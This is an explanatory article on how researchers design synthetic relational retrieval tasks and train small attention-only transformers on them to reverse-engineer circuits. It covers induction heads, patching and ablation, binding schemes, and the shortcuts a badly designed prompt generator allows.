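# Synthetic relational retrieval tasks for reverse-engineering transformer circuits

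## What is a relational retrieval task, and what is a circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and a large transformer has far too many parts for anyone to trace them all. Some researchers therefore train very small transformers on invented tasks and try to work out the whole mechanism. A relational retrieval task is one of these. Its prompt states several facts, each of which ties an entity to a value through a relation, and then asks for one of the values:

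`Anna lives_in Paris , Ben lives_in Oslo , Anna works_in Rome , Clara lives_in Rome , Ben works_in Paris , lives_in Anna ?`

The correct answer is Paris. Two of the five facts mention Anna and three use the relation "lives_in", but only the first has both, so a model must use the entity and the relation together. Counting cities does not help, because Paris and Rome each occur twice. A list of everything the prompt mentions does not help either, because swapping Paris and Oslo in the first two facts changes the answer but not the list. The model needs binding, a representation of which entity goes with which attribute. The four facts that the query does not ask for are distractors.

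The format comes from *Investigating Relational Composition*, a project write-up in which each prompt contained five to eight facts of the form (E1 R E2 ,) followed by a query (R E1 ?). E1 is the entity, R is the relation, and E2 is the value the model must return. The English words above are there to help the reader, and arbitrary symbols would work equally well for the model.

Answering from the prompt differs from answering from memory. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" as an example of memory. A language model completes it with "Rome", although nothing in the prompt gives the city. The model learned the link during training and stores it in its weights, the numbers that stay fixed from one prompt to the next. Anna, however, may live in Paris in one prompt and in Oslo in another, so for her the weights can hold only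 a general procedure for finding the right fact. Ordinary text often mixes the two, for example when a question about where the Colosseum is follows a claim that it is in Oslo, but the subject here is retrieval from the prompt alone.

### What an attention head does

A transformer first splits its input into tokens. In the Anna prompt these are the words, the commas and the question mark, 23 in all. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and keeps one running vector for each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, so the final vector is the original token's vector plus everything the layers added. A last matrix converts the final vector at the end of the prompt into one score, or logit, for each possible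 next token. The token with the highest logit is the model's answer.

The models are decoder-only, so each position can draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones. Because the query comes last, the vectors at the first comma are the same whether the prompt goes on to ask about Anna, Ben or Clara. The model therefore has to store every fact in a form that works for any question. It gathers each fact's information at the comma, which is the first position after the whole fact. This position is called the "fact slot".

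Attention heads do the moving. A layer has several of them working in parallel, and researchers count both layers and heads from zero, so that L0H1 is the second head of the first layer. Write $x_t$ for the residual stream at position $t$. The head computes a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$ at the position that is to receive information, and a key $k_s = W_K x_s$ and a value vector $v_s = W_V x_s$ at every position $s$ that it might read. The four matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ belong to the head's trained weights. The dot product of query and key, scaled by the head's size $d$, gives each position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

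$$A_{t,s} = \text{softmax}_s\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

This is query-key matching. Suppose one of the five commas scores four points above the other four, and every other token scores far lower. That comma then gets about 93% of the weight, and its share quickly approaches 100% as its lead grows.

After computing its attention weights $A_{t,s}$, the head adds $W_O \sum_s A_{t,s} v_s$ to the residual stream at position $t$. When nearly all the weight is on one comma, the head in effect copies information from that comma. Elhage and colleagues stress that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the head reads, separately from $W_V$ and $W_O$, which determine what it moves. A fact slot therefore needs an address, which identifies the fact's entity and relation so that a query can match it, and a payload, which is the value the head should copy.

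Much of the work on small transformers uses "attention-only" models, which leave out the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) that follows each attention layer in a standard transformer. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each position's vector separately. Leaving MLPs out is a large omission, since they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues count their limited progress on MLPs as a major weakness of their work. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), associates MLPs with transforming features and retrieving stored factual knowledge, and attention with routing and combining information across positions. Retrieval from a prompt is mostly routing, so the omission probably matters less here than it would in a study of how models recall stored facts. But an attention-only model cannot show how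 a model with MLPs would divide the same work between its attention layers and its MLPs.

### The induction head

One layer of attention is not enough to answer the Anna prompt. The model must produce the answer at the question mark, where the first layer's input vector contains only the token and perhaps its position. A first-layer head therefore forms the same query there whoever the prompt asks about. It could retrieve "Anna" or a city, but it cannot use the name to choose the city. That choice requires a second layer, which can use the information the first layer moved.

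The simplest known circuit of this kind is the induction head, which continues a string that has occurred before. In an example from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), the surname "Dursley" is split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley", so the next token after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" should be "ley". Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then studied them across 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

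The first layer has a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. After this layer, the vector at the first "ley" therefore encodes both "ley" and the fact that "Durs" came before it.

The second layer contains the induction head. At the final "Durs", it forms a query from the current token. Its keys come from the previous-token head's output, so the key at each position encodes the token before it. The query therefore best matches the position after an earlier "Durs", which is the first "ley". The head attends there and copies the token, raising the logit of "ley". Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition when one head's output helps form a later head's keys.

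The procedure works for any tokens A and B, and researchers write it as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though statistics learned from English are useless on such a sequence. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on repeated random sequences. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Because this definition covers only behavior, a head in a large model could meet it without having the two-step mechanism.

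It is less certain how much induction heads explain in larger models. Olsson and colleagues proposed them as the main source of in-context learning, a model's improvement at prediction as its prompt gets longer. They rate their evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models but only correlational in large ones. Crosbie and Shutova have since added some causal evidence in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. When they disabled a small share of the induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32%, bringing it close to random guessing.

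An induction head by itself cannot answer the query about Anna. At the question mark, it has nothing to copy, because no question mark occurs earlier in the prompt. "Anna" was followed earlier by "lives_in" and "works_in", which are relations, not cities. "lives_in" was followed by three cities, Paris, Oslo and Rome, but when the head reaches "lives_in" in the query, the entity that would decide between them has not yet appeared. Matching two tokens also fails, because the string "lives_in Anna" occurs nowhere among the facts.

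If the query kept the order of the facts, as in "Anna lives_in ?", it would repeat the start of the first fact word for word, and an induction head that matches on two preceding tokens could find the next word, Paris. *Investigating Relational Composition* gives this as its reason for reversing the order. Elhage and colleagues report that some two-layer models do develop heads that look further back than one token.

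Reversing the query rules out the literal shortcut, but one layer can still gather earlier tokens at a later position, and the next can still match against what the first gathered. A fact slot now has to collect the entity, the relation and the value, and the query has to match on the entity and relation even though it gives them in an order that the facts never used. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a two-layer attention-only model that solves the task perfectly using a similar scheme.

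### Circuits and the evidence for them

A transformer is a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and whose edges carry one component's output into another. A circuit is a part of that graph that produces a given behaviour. In the "Durs" example, it consists of the previous-token head, the induction head and the edges that connect them to each other and to the input and output. A circuit can be much smaller than the whole graph. Conmy and colleagues automatically searched GPT-2 Small, an early language model, for the circuit that completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The search kept 68 of some 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

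To support the claim that a set of components $S$ is the circuit, researchers usually look for two properties. Let $M$ be a measure of performance, such as accuracy, averaged over the prompts that show the behaviour. Barez and colleagues define

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{model with } S \text{ disabled})}{M(\text{full model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{model with only } S \text{ active})}{M(\text{full model})}.$$

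If a model answers every prompt correctly and its accuracy drops to 20% without $S$, the necessity of $S$ is 0.8. High scores on both measures show that the components in $S$ produce the model's correct answers on those prompts. Other prompts may depend on different components, and a smaller set might work as well. The scores also do not show what each component computes. To find that out, researchers rely mainly on three other tools.

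A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to read a variable from a model's activations, the vectors it computes on a prompt. For the Anna task, one could record the residual stream at thousands of fact slots and train a probe to name the city in each fact. High accuracy on new prompts shows that a linear classifier can read the city from the residual stream, but not that the model uses that information. Researchers prefer linear probes partly because a more complex classifier may infer things that the network never uses, a risk that Belinkov discusses in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Linear probes reduce this risk but can still detect information that the network doesn't use.

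Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves an activation, and substitutes it for the corresponding activation during a run on a second prompt. For example, the first prompt could be a copy of the Anna prompt in which the first fact reads "Anna lives_in Lima", and the second could be the original. The experimenter saves the residual stream after Layer 0 at the copy's first comma and inserts it at the same comma in the original. If the answer changes from Paris to Lima, the information that decides the answer passes through that comma. If it stays Paris, later layers are probably getting the city from somewhere else, perhaps from the city's own token.

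Patching can show that an activation causes a difference in output between two prompts, but it can't show how the model uses what the prompts have in common. The Lima patch doesn't show how the model matches Anna, since Anna is in both versions. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Putting an activation from a working prompt into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary. Suppose that a match requires both the entity and the relation, that two separate heads supply them, and that the corrupted prompt has both wrong. Restoring either head alone then doesn't restore the match, while corrupting either in the working prompt breaks it. If instead two heads each copy the right city, restoring one is enough, and corrupting one may have no visible effect.

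Ablation is a cruder method that removes a component's output, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts, and measures what the model loses. A large loss shows that the model depended on the component, but not which information it needed, because ablation removes everything the component was writing. Some of the loss may also come from the intervention itself, since the altered activations may be unlike any the model normally produces. A small loss can also mislead, because some models have backup heads that contribute little until another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that adds ten points to the correct logit would appear to add only three.

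## Why study an invented task instead of a language model?

The alternative is to take an existing language model and trace how it performs one task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name not repeated in the second clause. Their work became a standard example in the field, and the difficulties they and later researchers met are much of the reason to invent a task instead.

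The circuit they describe uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and its core works in three steps. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first one and record that the name has occurred before, and where. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this information into the queries of some later heads called name movers. A name mover copies whichever name it attends to. The altered query steers its attention away from John, so it copies Mary.

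The circuit includes four more classes of head. Previous-token heads and induction heads provide a second signal that John is repeated, though induction heads are better known for copying. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps to guard against confident mistakes. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the main name movers, backup name movers took over and the model's score fell by only 5%.

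That score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. It averages 3.56 in the full model, and the circuit alone keeps 87% of it. But the circuit includes only attention heads, and the model can't do the task when the experimenters disable every MLP after the first layer.

### What the experimenter gains

In natural sentences, words that seem irrelevant to the task can affect a model's answers. Wang and colleagues filled their sentence templates with random places and objects, assuming it doesn't matter whether John hands over a drink or a book. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tried eight objects in 300 sentences. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. They found a direction in the residual stream that was strongly active on the "keys" sentences, and an automatic labelling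 tool associates it with cryptographic keys. Removing this direction did not improve accuracy on those sentences, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%, and the cause of the failures is still unknown.

Some of the errors may come from how answers were scored. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accepted an answer only if the first word the model produced was the right name, which gave an overall accuracy of 79.7%. This rule rejects other valid English continuations, such as "gave the keys to the neighbour". Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, and found that GPT-2 small gives the right one a higher probability than the other 99.3% of the time, although that probability averages just 49%.

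In a relational retrieval task, the experimenter writes the program that generates the prompts, so each prompt has one correct answer and the experimenter knows everything that can differ between prompts: the number and order of the facts, the entity, relation and value in each fact, and the query. These are the variables to probe for. Running the same probe before and after a layer shows whether that layer brought a variable to a given position. But these variables describe only the input, and the model may compute others, as GPT-2 small does when it records where a repeated name first appeared.

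An invented task can also use meaningless symbols. GPT-2 has learned associations with the word "keys" from its training text, but a model trained on the invented task has none to learn for "entity 12", because its value is random in every prompt.

Data for an invented task is easy to generate. *Investigating Relational Composition* trained its model on 16 million generated prompts and tested it on 8,000 others. Small models also take little compute to retrain, so researchers can run experiments that are rarely practical with a language model. Ablating a head tests only the finished model, whereas retraining without that head shows whether the model could have learned the task some other way. Researchers can also change the prompts, for example by reversing the order of the query, and see whether a different circuit develops.

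A model with few heads allows exhaustive tests. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete, meaning it included everything the model uses for the task. If it is, removing any subset of its heads should have about the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try. The circuit looked complete when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but a search for bad cases found subsets for which the circuit's score and the full model's differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the full model's average score. A model with two layers of two heads has only 16 subsets of heads, and a researcher can test them all in minutes.

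A circuit found in a language model may also fail to explain the model's errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small on a sample of 100,000 prompts and found 884 on which it preferred the wrong name. They then ran Wang and colleagues' circuit, replacing all other heads with their averages. The circuit agreed with the full model on about 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15% of those it got wrong. On the remaining errors, the circuit gave the correct name, so it lacks whatever caused the model to get them wrong.

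Zhang and colleagues recovered much of what was missing by restoring 63 combinations of a head and a token position, which raised the share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75% on a fresh test set. Some of the restored information again came from the object. When they replaced the object word with "snack" in the added heads' input, the circuit went back to the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts whose errors it had newly reproduced.

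An account of a model that answers every prompt correctly has no errors to explain. This makes the account simpler but removes one way to test it, because the measure Zhang and colleagues use is undefined for a model without errors. They show that a circuit can reproduce nearly every correct answer and still omit influences on the model's choice. For a model that makes no errors, researchers have to look for such omissions by intervening on its activations.

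### The question behind fact slots

These advantages would apply to many invented tasks. The reason for choosing one with entities, relations and values comes from a survey, *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), which the makers of the fact-slot model name as their motivation. Much interpretability research assumes that a model represents its input as a sum of feature vectors,

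$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where each direction $v_i$ stands for one feature and the number $a_i$ says how strongly it is present. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that searches for such directions. It learns a large dictionary of them and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few. Wattenberg and Viégas argue that even a perfect dictionary would leave out how the model combines its features.

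Suppose a model stores two facts, "Anna lives in Paris" and "Ben lives in Oslo", in one vector by adding the vectors for the people and cities. The result is $a + p + b + o$, where $a$, $p$, $b$ and $o$ are the vectors for Anna, Paris, Ben and Oslo. If Anna moves to Oslo and Ben to Paris, the sum is $a + o + b + p$, which is the same vector. Like a list of what the prompt mentions, the sum doesn't show who lives where.

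Wattenberg and Viégas sort most of the proposed remedies into three families. The first, additive matrix binding, multiplies each vector by a matrix that marks its role before adding. An ordered pair $(x, y)$ becomes $Ax + By$, which generally differs from $Ay + Bx$. One matrix for people and one for cities would not be enough for two facts in a single vector, because the total $A(a+b) + B(p+o)$ is again unchanged when Anna and Ben swap cities. Each fact needs its own pair of matrices:

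$$r = A_1 a + B_1 p + A_2 b + B_2 o.$$

Now the swap changes $r$. If the matrices keep the directions nearly perpendicular, the dot product of $r$ with $B_1 p$ is about one when Paris belongs to the first fact and about zero otherwise. A transformer can also separate the facts by storing each at its own token position, and then it only needs to mark the roles within each fact. Attention suits this scheme because each head has its own matrices.

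Tensor binding multiplies the two vectors of a fact together. The outer product $a p^T$ is a table containing every entry of $a$ times every entry of $p$, and the two facts give

$$M = a p^T + b o^T.$$

To find where Anna lives, we compute $M^T a = (a \cdot a)\,p + (b \cdot a)\,o$. If the vectors for Anna and Ben are perpendicular and have length one, the result is exactly $p$. Adding more facts doesn't mix up the pairs, but the table for a residual stream of 256 numbers has 65,536 entries, so a network would have to compress it and accept some error. Wattenberg and Viégas find it less obvious how a transformer would implement this.

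The third family works by reference. For example, "Anna" and "Paris" could carry one tag and "Ben" and "Oslo" another, so that the model finds Anna's city by looking for the matching tag. The tag could also be a pointer that gives the other token's position.

Each scheme could mislead a researcher who looks only for features, in one of two ways. The first is what Wattenberg and Viégas call "feature multiplicity". Under matrix binding, Paris has the direction $B_1 p$ as the city of the first fact and $B_2 p$ as the city of the second. An SAE would probably list these as two features, although both represent Paris. Someone who wanted the model to ignore Paris might remove only one. Tensor binding is worse because each person-city pair gets its own direction, so 100 people and 100 cities would produce 10,000 directions.

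The second problem is "dark matter", information in the model that the usual search misses. Any one of those 10,000 pairs may be too rare in the data for an SAE to learn its direction. A tag may be even harder to find, because it only has to match another tag in the same prompt. If the tags are effectively random from one prompt to the next, they have no fixed meaning to discover.

Wattenberg and Viégas worked out these conjectures for idealized vectors and called for experiments on toy models that learn to compose. In response, *Investigating Relational Composition* examined how a model builds the vector that ties an entity to its attribute. *Order by Scale* reports a mechanism that belongs to none of the three families. A small attention-only transformer encoded the order of two items by their relative strength, roughly as $2x + y$ differs from $x + 2y$. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded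 Latents for Relational Composition* describes SAEs trained on that model. Some of their latents, the entries of the learned dictionary, tracked the order by how strongly they activated, so a researcher who checked only whether a latent was active would miss it. Researchers could easily have overlooked this possibility without a trained model to examine.

### The same task in a minimal model

Indirect object identification allows a direct comparison because Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on that task alone in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. The input is a start marker, three names and a marker at which the model must answer. The answer is the name that appears only once, so it is John after "John, Mary, Mary" and Mary after "John, Mary, John". With six names there are 60 possible sequences.

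| | GPT-2 small (Wang and colleagues) | Minimal model (Adhikari) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Predicting the next token of natural text | This task only |
| Size | 12 layers of 12 heads, with MLPs; 124 million parameters | 1 layer of 2 heads, no MLPs; a few hundred parameters |
| Accuracy | Prefers the right name to the other on 99.3% of prompts | 100% |
| Circuit | 26 heads in seven classes | Both heads |
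| Mechanism | Detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it, copy the other | Add both names, subtract the repeated one |

Suppose the names are John, Mary, John. In the minimal model, the first head's output lies close to the direction Mary + John, and the second head's output lies close to Mary − John. Adding these two directions cancels John and leaves twice Mary. The match is only approximate, because the second head also writes a little in the first head's direction.

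A one-layer model can't use GPT-2's method. Its query at the answer marker is always the same, as at the question mark in the Anna prompt, so the attention scores for the first two names can't depend on which of them the third name repeats. The repetition can affect the answer only through the third name. On average, the second head puts about half its attention on that name and nearly a quarter on each of the others. If John is the repeated name, a head that simply subtracted each name in proportion to its attention would lower John's score by about three quarters and Mary's by about one quarter. If the first head had raised both scores by one, Mary's would end up higher. The trained head does something more complicated, but this arithmetic shows that the task doesn't require any head to detect a duplicate first.

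Adhikari could also retrain the model with parts missing. With one head instead of two, it gave each name a probability of about 50%. Without information about token positions, its accuracy was about 70%. A model with two layers of one head each also solved the task, but its second layer relied on what the first had gathered. When Adhikari removed the first layer's output from the second layer's queries, accuracy collapsed almost completely. The task and the names were the same, so the change in architecture was enough to produce a different circuit.

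The minimal model's perfect score is weak evidence that it computes the answers. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so none were left for testing, and a model that had memorized the 60 answers would have scored just as well. The evidence that the minimal model computes its answers comes from the analysis of its heads.

Despite this clarity, the small model may not learn the same circuit as the large one, and here it did not. Adhikari suggests that circuits in language models may be more complicated than a task requires because the same components serve many tasks. That is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate this cause because the two models also differ in depth, vocabulary, training method and the variety of their prompts. Wang and colleagues suspect that backup heads result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. If so, researchers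 who train a model without dropout may never see a backup head in it.

GPT-2 small also doesn't offer one fixed circuit to compare with. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second. The name mover L9H9 worked in both groups but received different signals. Earlier heads marked the right name as the second item of a pair when it came second, but gave vaguer cues when it came first. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence instead.

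An invented task gives the experimenter control by removing real words, varied sentences, often the MLPs, and all the other work that a language model's heads do. Any of these may shape the circuits in a language model, so a circuit found in a small model shows only that a transformer can learn a certain mechanism. It also gives researchers a precise hypothesis to test in larger models. Both uses depend on the design of the task, because a poorly designed generator can let a model reach 100% accuracy through a shortcut, a rule simpler than the one the experimenter intended.

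## How is the task designed so that only retrieval solves it?

A model can use a shortcut instead of retrieval if the shortcut works on the prompts that the generator produces. In the Anna prompt, three rules simpler than retrieval all give the answer Paris: taking the value of the first fact, the first fact about Anna, or the first fact with "lives_in". The experimenter has to think of such rules in advance and generate enough prompts on which they fail.

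### Guessing by position

The fact-slot model's prompts contain five to eight facts. Picking one of the prompt's values at random gives the right answer about 20% of the time with five facts and about 12.5% with eight. Varying the number of facts also moves the question mark between the 23rd and the 35th token, so the model can't tie its answer to one fixed position.

Guessing works much better when the answer is often in the same place, which can happen by accident. For *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on programs with 16 lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", followed by a query for one variable. To find w, the model must follow the chain from w to j to k to 2. Chains have up to four steps, and the programs also contain distractor chains, some of which branch off the correct chain. The experimenters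 made long chains common so that the model couldn't succeed by taking the number at the end of the longest chain. But long chains have to start early in the program, so the answer was often on line 1 or 2.

The model first learned a shortcut. Its accuracy jumped from about 12% to 56% while it mostly returned the number on line 1, or the one on line 2 if that line had a number. It later learned to follow chains, which brought its accuracy above 99.9% on the test programs, but it kept the line-1 shortcut. Wu, Geiger and Millière took programs with the answer on line 1, changed that number in a copy, and patched the copy's activation into the last token's position early in the network. The model switched to the new number over 80% of the time. The answer had therefore reached the output position before layers 6 to 9, which contain the heads that follow chains. A researcher who studied only those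 programs would have mistaken the shortcut for the whole mechanism.

Relational retrieval makes this problem easy to avoid. A line of a program must come after the lines it depends on, but the facts in a prompt are independent, so the generator can shuffle them freely and pick any of them to ask about. A rule that always reads the same slot then does no better than random guessing.

Reversing the query blocks the induction shortcut, but it doesn't force the model to use both the entity and the relation.

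### Matching one attribute

Suppose a model ignores the relation, looks for facts about the queried entity, and guesses if it finds several. Let $n$ be the number of facts and $p$ the chance that a given distractor shares the entity. If $K$ distractors share it, the model is right with probability $1/(K+1)$. If the generator draws the facts independently, the average is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{k+1}\binom{n-1}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-1-k} = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{np}.$$

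To calculate these scores, we need the number of entities and relations. *Investigating Relational Composition*, the paper on the fact-slot model, reports 1,000 entity-relation pairs and 100 possible values, but not the number of entities. It calls the entity E1 and the value E2, so both probably come from one pool of 100, which would leave 10 relations. If so, $p$ is 0.01 for the entity, and the entity-only rule scores $(1-0.99^8)/0.08$, or 96.6%, on prompts with eight facts. For a rule that matches only the relation, $p$ is 0.1 and the score is 71.2%.

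| Rule | 5 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Always read the same slot | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Match the relation, guess among ties | 81.9% | 71.2% |
| Match the entity, guess among ties | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Match the entity, when no entity occurs twice in a prompt | 100% | 100% |

(A wrong fact sometimes holds the right value by luck, which would add less than one point to any of these scores.)

Ignoring the relation lowers accuracy so little because only 6.8% of the eight-fact prompts contain a second fact about the queried entity. In the rest, the name alone determines the answer. An experimenter who counted 95% accuracy as success could end up analysing a model that never uses the relation.

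The problem in the last row of the table is more worrying because even a perfect score would not reveal it. If no entity occurs twice in a prompt, the model can solve the task without the relation, just by looking up a name. The sampling rule used for the fact-slot model is not stated. Probes can recover the relation at that model's fact slots, but that doesn't show that the model uses it.

They probably excluded repeated pairs from each prompt, because they report a perfect score on their 8,000 test prompts. If they had drawn every fact independently from the 1,000 pairs, with five, six, seven and eight facts equally common, the queried pair would have occurred twice in about 44 of those prompts, nearly always with two different values. Nothing in those prompts would have shown which value was correct, so any model would have got about half of them wrong. They could have excluded repeats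 by drawing distinct pairs, which would leave the entity-only rule at 96.9% on eight facts, or by drawing distinct entities, which would raise it to 100%.

A direct test of whether the model uses only the name is to give it the Anna prompt twice, once with the query "lives_in Anna ?" and once with "works_in Anna ?". A model that uses only the name could answer Paris to the first and Rome to the second by chance alone.

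It is more reliable to build the distractors on purpose. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) did this in *ReaSCAN* after finding a similar weakness in gSCAN, an earlier benchmark in which a model reads a command such as "walk to the red square" and steers an agent through a grid of objects. One gSCAN test was meant to test whether models can combine "yellow" and "square" without having seen the two words together. But the model needed both words in only 62.7% of the examples. Colour alone was enough in 25.2%, and shape alone in 10.6%.

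In ReaSCAN, the generator alters the command, for example by changing one attribute or by swapping attributes between two of the objects it mentions. It then adds a distractor, an object that would be the right target for the altered command, so a model that ignores the altered part is likely to choose the wrong object. ReaSCAN tested two models. On the longest training commands, the one based on an LSTM, an older kind of network, averaged 52.8% with these distractors and 89.8% with random ones, although its three runs with these distractors varied widely. The other model, which represents the objects as a graph, scored 96.9% and 98.0%. Random distractors thus hid most of the difference between the two models.

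In a relational retrieval task, the generator could give every prompt at least one distractor with the queried entity and one with the queried relation. A rule that matches only the entity or only the relation would then score at most 50%. In the Anna prompt, matching only the name gives a one-in-two chance of choosing the right answer, and matching only "lives_in" gives a one-in-three chance.

### Familiar facts in new prompts

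Choosing Anna's city at random in each prompt keeps the model from storing it in its weights. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) goes further by changing what every symbol means from prompt to prompt. Each prompt lists products from one or more finite groups, which are sets of elements with a multiplication table that obeys certain rules, and the model has to complete a final product such as "dp =". The generator reassigns the elements to 16 symbols for each prompt, so "c" may stand for different elements in different prompts.

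In this task, the model can use retrieval as a shortcut. With 200 facts in the prompt, it can answer about 90% of the queries by copying an earlier fact, compared with 45% with 50 facts. Adding facts therefore makes copying more useful, whereas in relational retrieval it makes guessing harder. To test whether the model could do more than copy, Todd and colleagues removed the queried product and its mirror image ("pd =") from the rest of the prompt. With enough facts, the model still answered nearly all of these queries, an ability it acquired abruptly during training.

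They also wrote a short program for each of five rules the model might use, and measured how many prompts each program could solve. One rule recognises the identity element, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Another, associativity, chains several products together. Averaged over prompt lengths, associativity could solve 16.9% of the prompts where copying was impossible, not counting those the other rules could already solve. But on prompts built to supply exactly the facts associativity needs, the model scored only about 60%, compared with at least 97% on the prompts built for each of the other rules. So the share of prompts a rule could solve is a poor guide to whether the model has learned it. Measuring it is still useful because an experimenter can run the programs before training to find out which shortcuts would work on the generated prompts.

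The fact-slot model could not solve the task by memorising whole prompts. The 1,000 pairs and 100 values make 100,000 possible facts, and so roughly $10^{25}$ prompts of five facts, of which training covered only 16 million. But each individual fact appeared about 1,000 times during training, if the generator drew them evenly. The test prompts were therefore new arrangements of familiar facts, and the model could have learned a separate representation for each of the 1,000 pairs.

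Holding out some entity-relation pairs would test this. The training data would omit "Clara works_in" but include Clara with other relations and "works_in" with other people. A model that builds its address from an entity part and a relation part should handle the new pair, while one with a separate entry for each pair should fail. The fact-slot study reports no such test. Its evidence on how the model builds the address comes from the model's activations.

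A very simple mechanism can pass a test of this kind. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, trained an attention-only model with one layer and one head to find a target, such as the red circle, in a grid of 36 cells. It scored 100% on red circles although the training data contained none. Each cell attends to the words of the command, and each matching word adds to the cell's score, so a cell that matches on both colour and shape scores higher than a cell that matches on only one. The same calculation could pick out the fact that matches both Anna and "lives_in". But the grid task is easier because each cell's vector contains both colour and shape from the start, whereas in a relational retrieval prompt the entity and the relation are separate tokens that the model has to combine.

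A model can also fail on held-out material because its training data never showed the distinction being tested. In ReaSCAN's training data, a command can ask for the red square that is in the same row as a blue cylinder *and* in the same column as a green circle. One test replaces "and" with "that is", so that the second condition applies to the cylinder instead of the square. Sikarwar and colleagues noticed that in the training commands, both phrases always add a condition on the target. Their best model scored 27.3% on the test, and 93% of its answers were the same as when they changed "that is" back to "and". It had learned to treat the two phrases alike, which fitted all its training data. When they included such nested commands in training and tested on commands nested one level deeper, accuracy was 85.6%.

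A mechanism that works perfectly on eight facts could fail on 50 even if it still ranks the right fact first, because the softmax divides attention among more competitors. In the earlier example with five commas, the comma that scored four points above the others got 93% of the attention. With 50 commas and the same lead, it would get only 53%. The mechanism could also fail because the model was never trained on positions that far along, and we would learn little from that failure about how it matches facts. The reported results for the fact-slot model stop at eight facts, though a key-value study described later did test longer prompts.

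### What a perfect score rules out

The fact-slot model answered all 8,000 test prompts correctly. If its true error rate were $\varepsilon$, the chance of this would be $(1-\varepsilon)^{8000}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/8000} \approx 0.037\%.$$

With 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 0.04%. If entities can repeat, this is strong evidence against the entity-only rule, which would be 96.6% accurate and so make about 270 errors in 8,000 eight-fact prompts. It is much weaker evidence against rare failures, because a model that is wrong once in 10,000 prompts would still have a 45% chance of a perfect score.

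The bound also applies only to the overall error rate on prompts from the same generator. For example, the model might fail when three or more facts concern the queried entity. With eight facts per prompt and entities drawn independently from a set of 100, only about 16 of the 8,000 test prompts would be like this. Even if the model answered all 16 correctly, its error rate on such prompts could be as high as 17%. If entities never repeat within a prompt, the test set contains no such prompts and gives no bound for them. Since prompts are easy to generate, the experimenter can test 8,000 of each kind that matters and get the tighter bound for each.

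### A perfect score on stated relations only

Changing the kind of question can matter more than using any rare prompt. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied transitive inference, which means inferring "A is greater than C" from "A is greater than B" and "B is greater than C". The task used seven items, A to G, in a hidden order. Each item was an image of a handwritten character, and each prompt had new images in a new order, so the model could not store the order in its weights.

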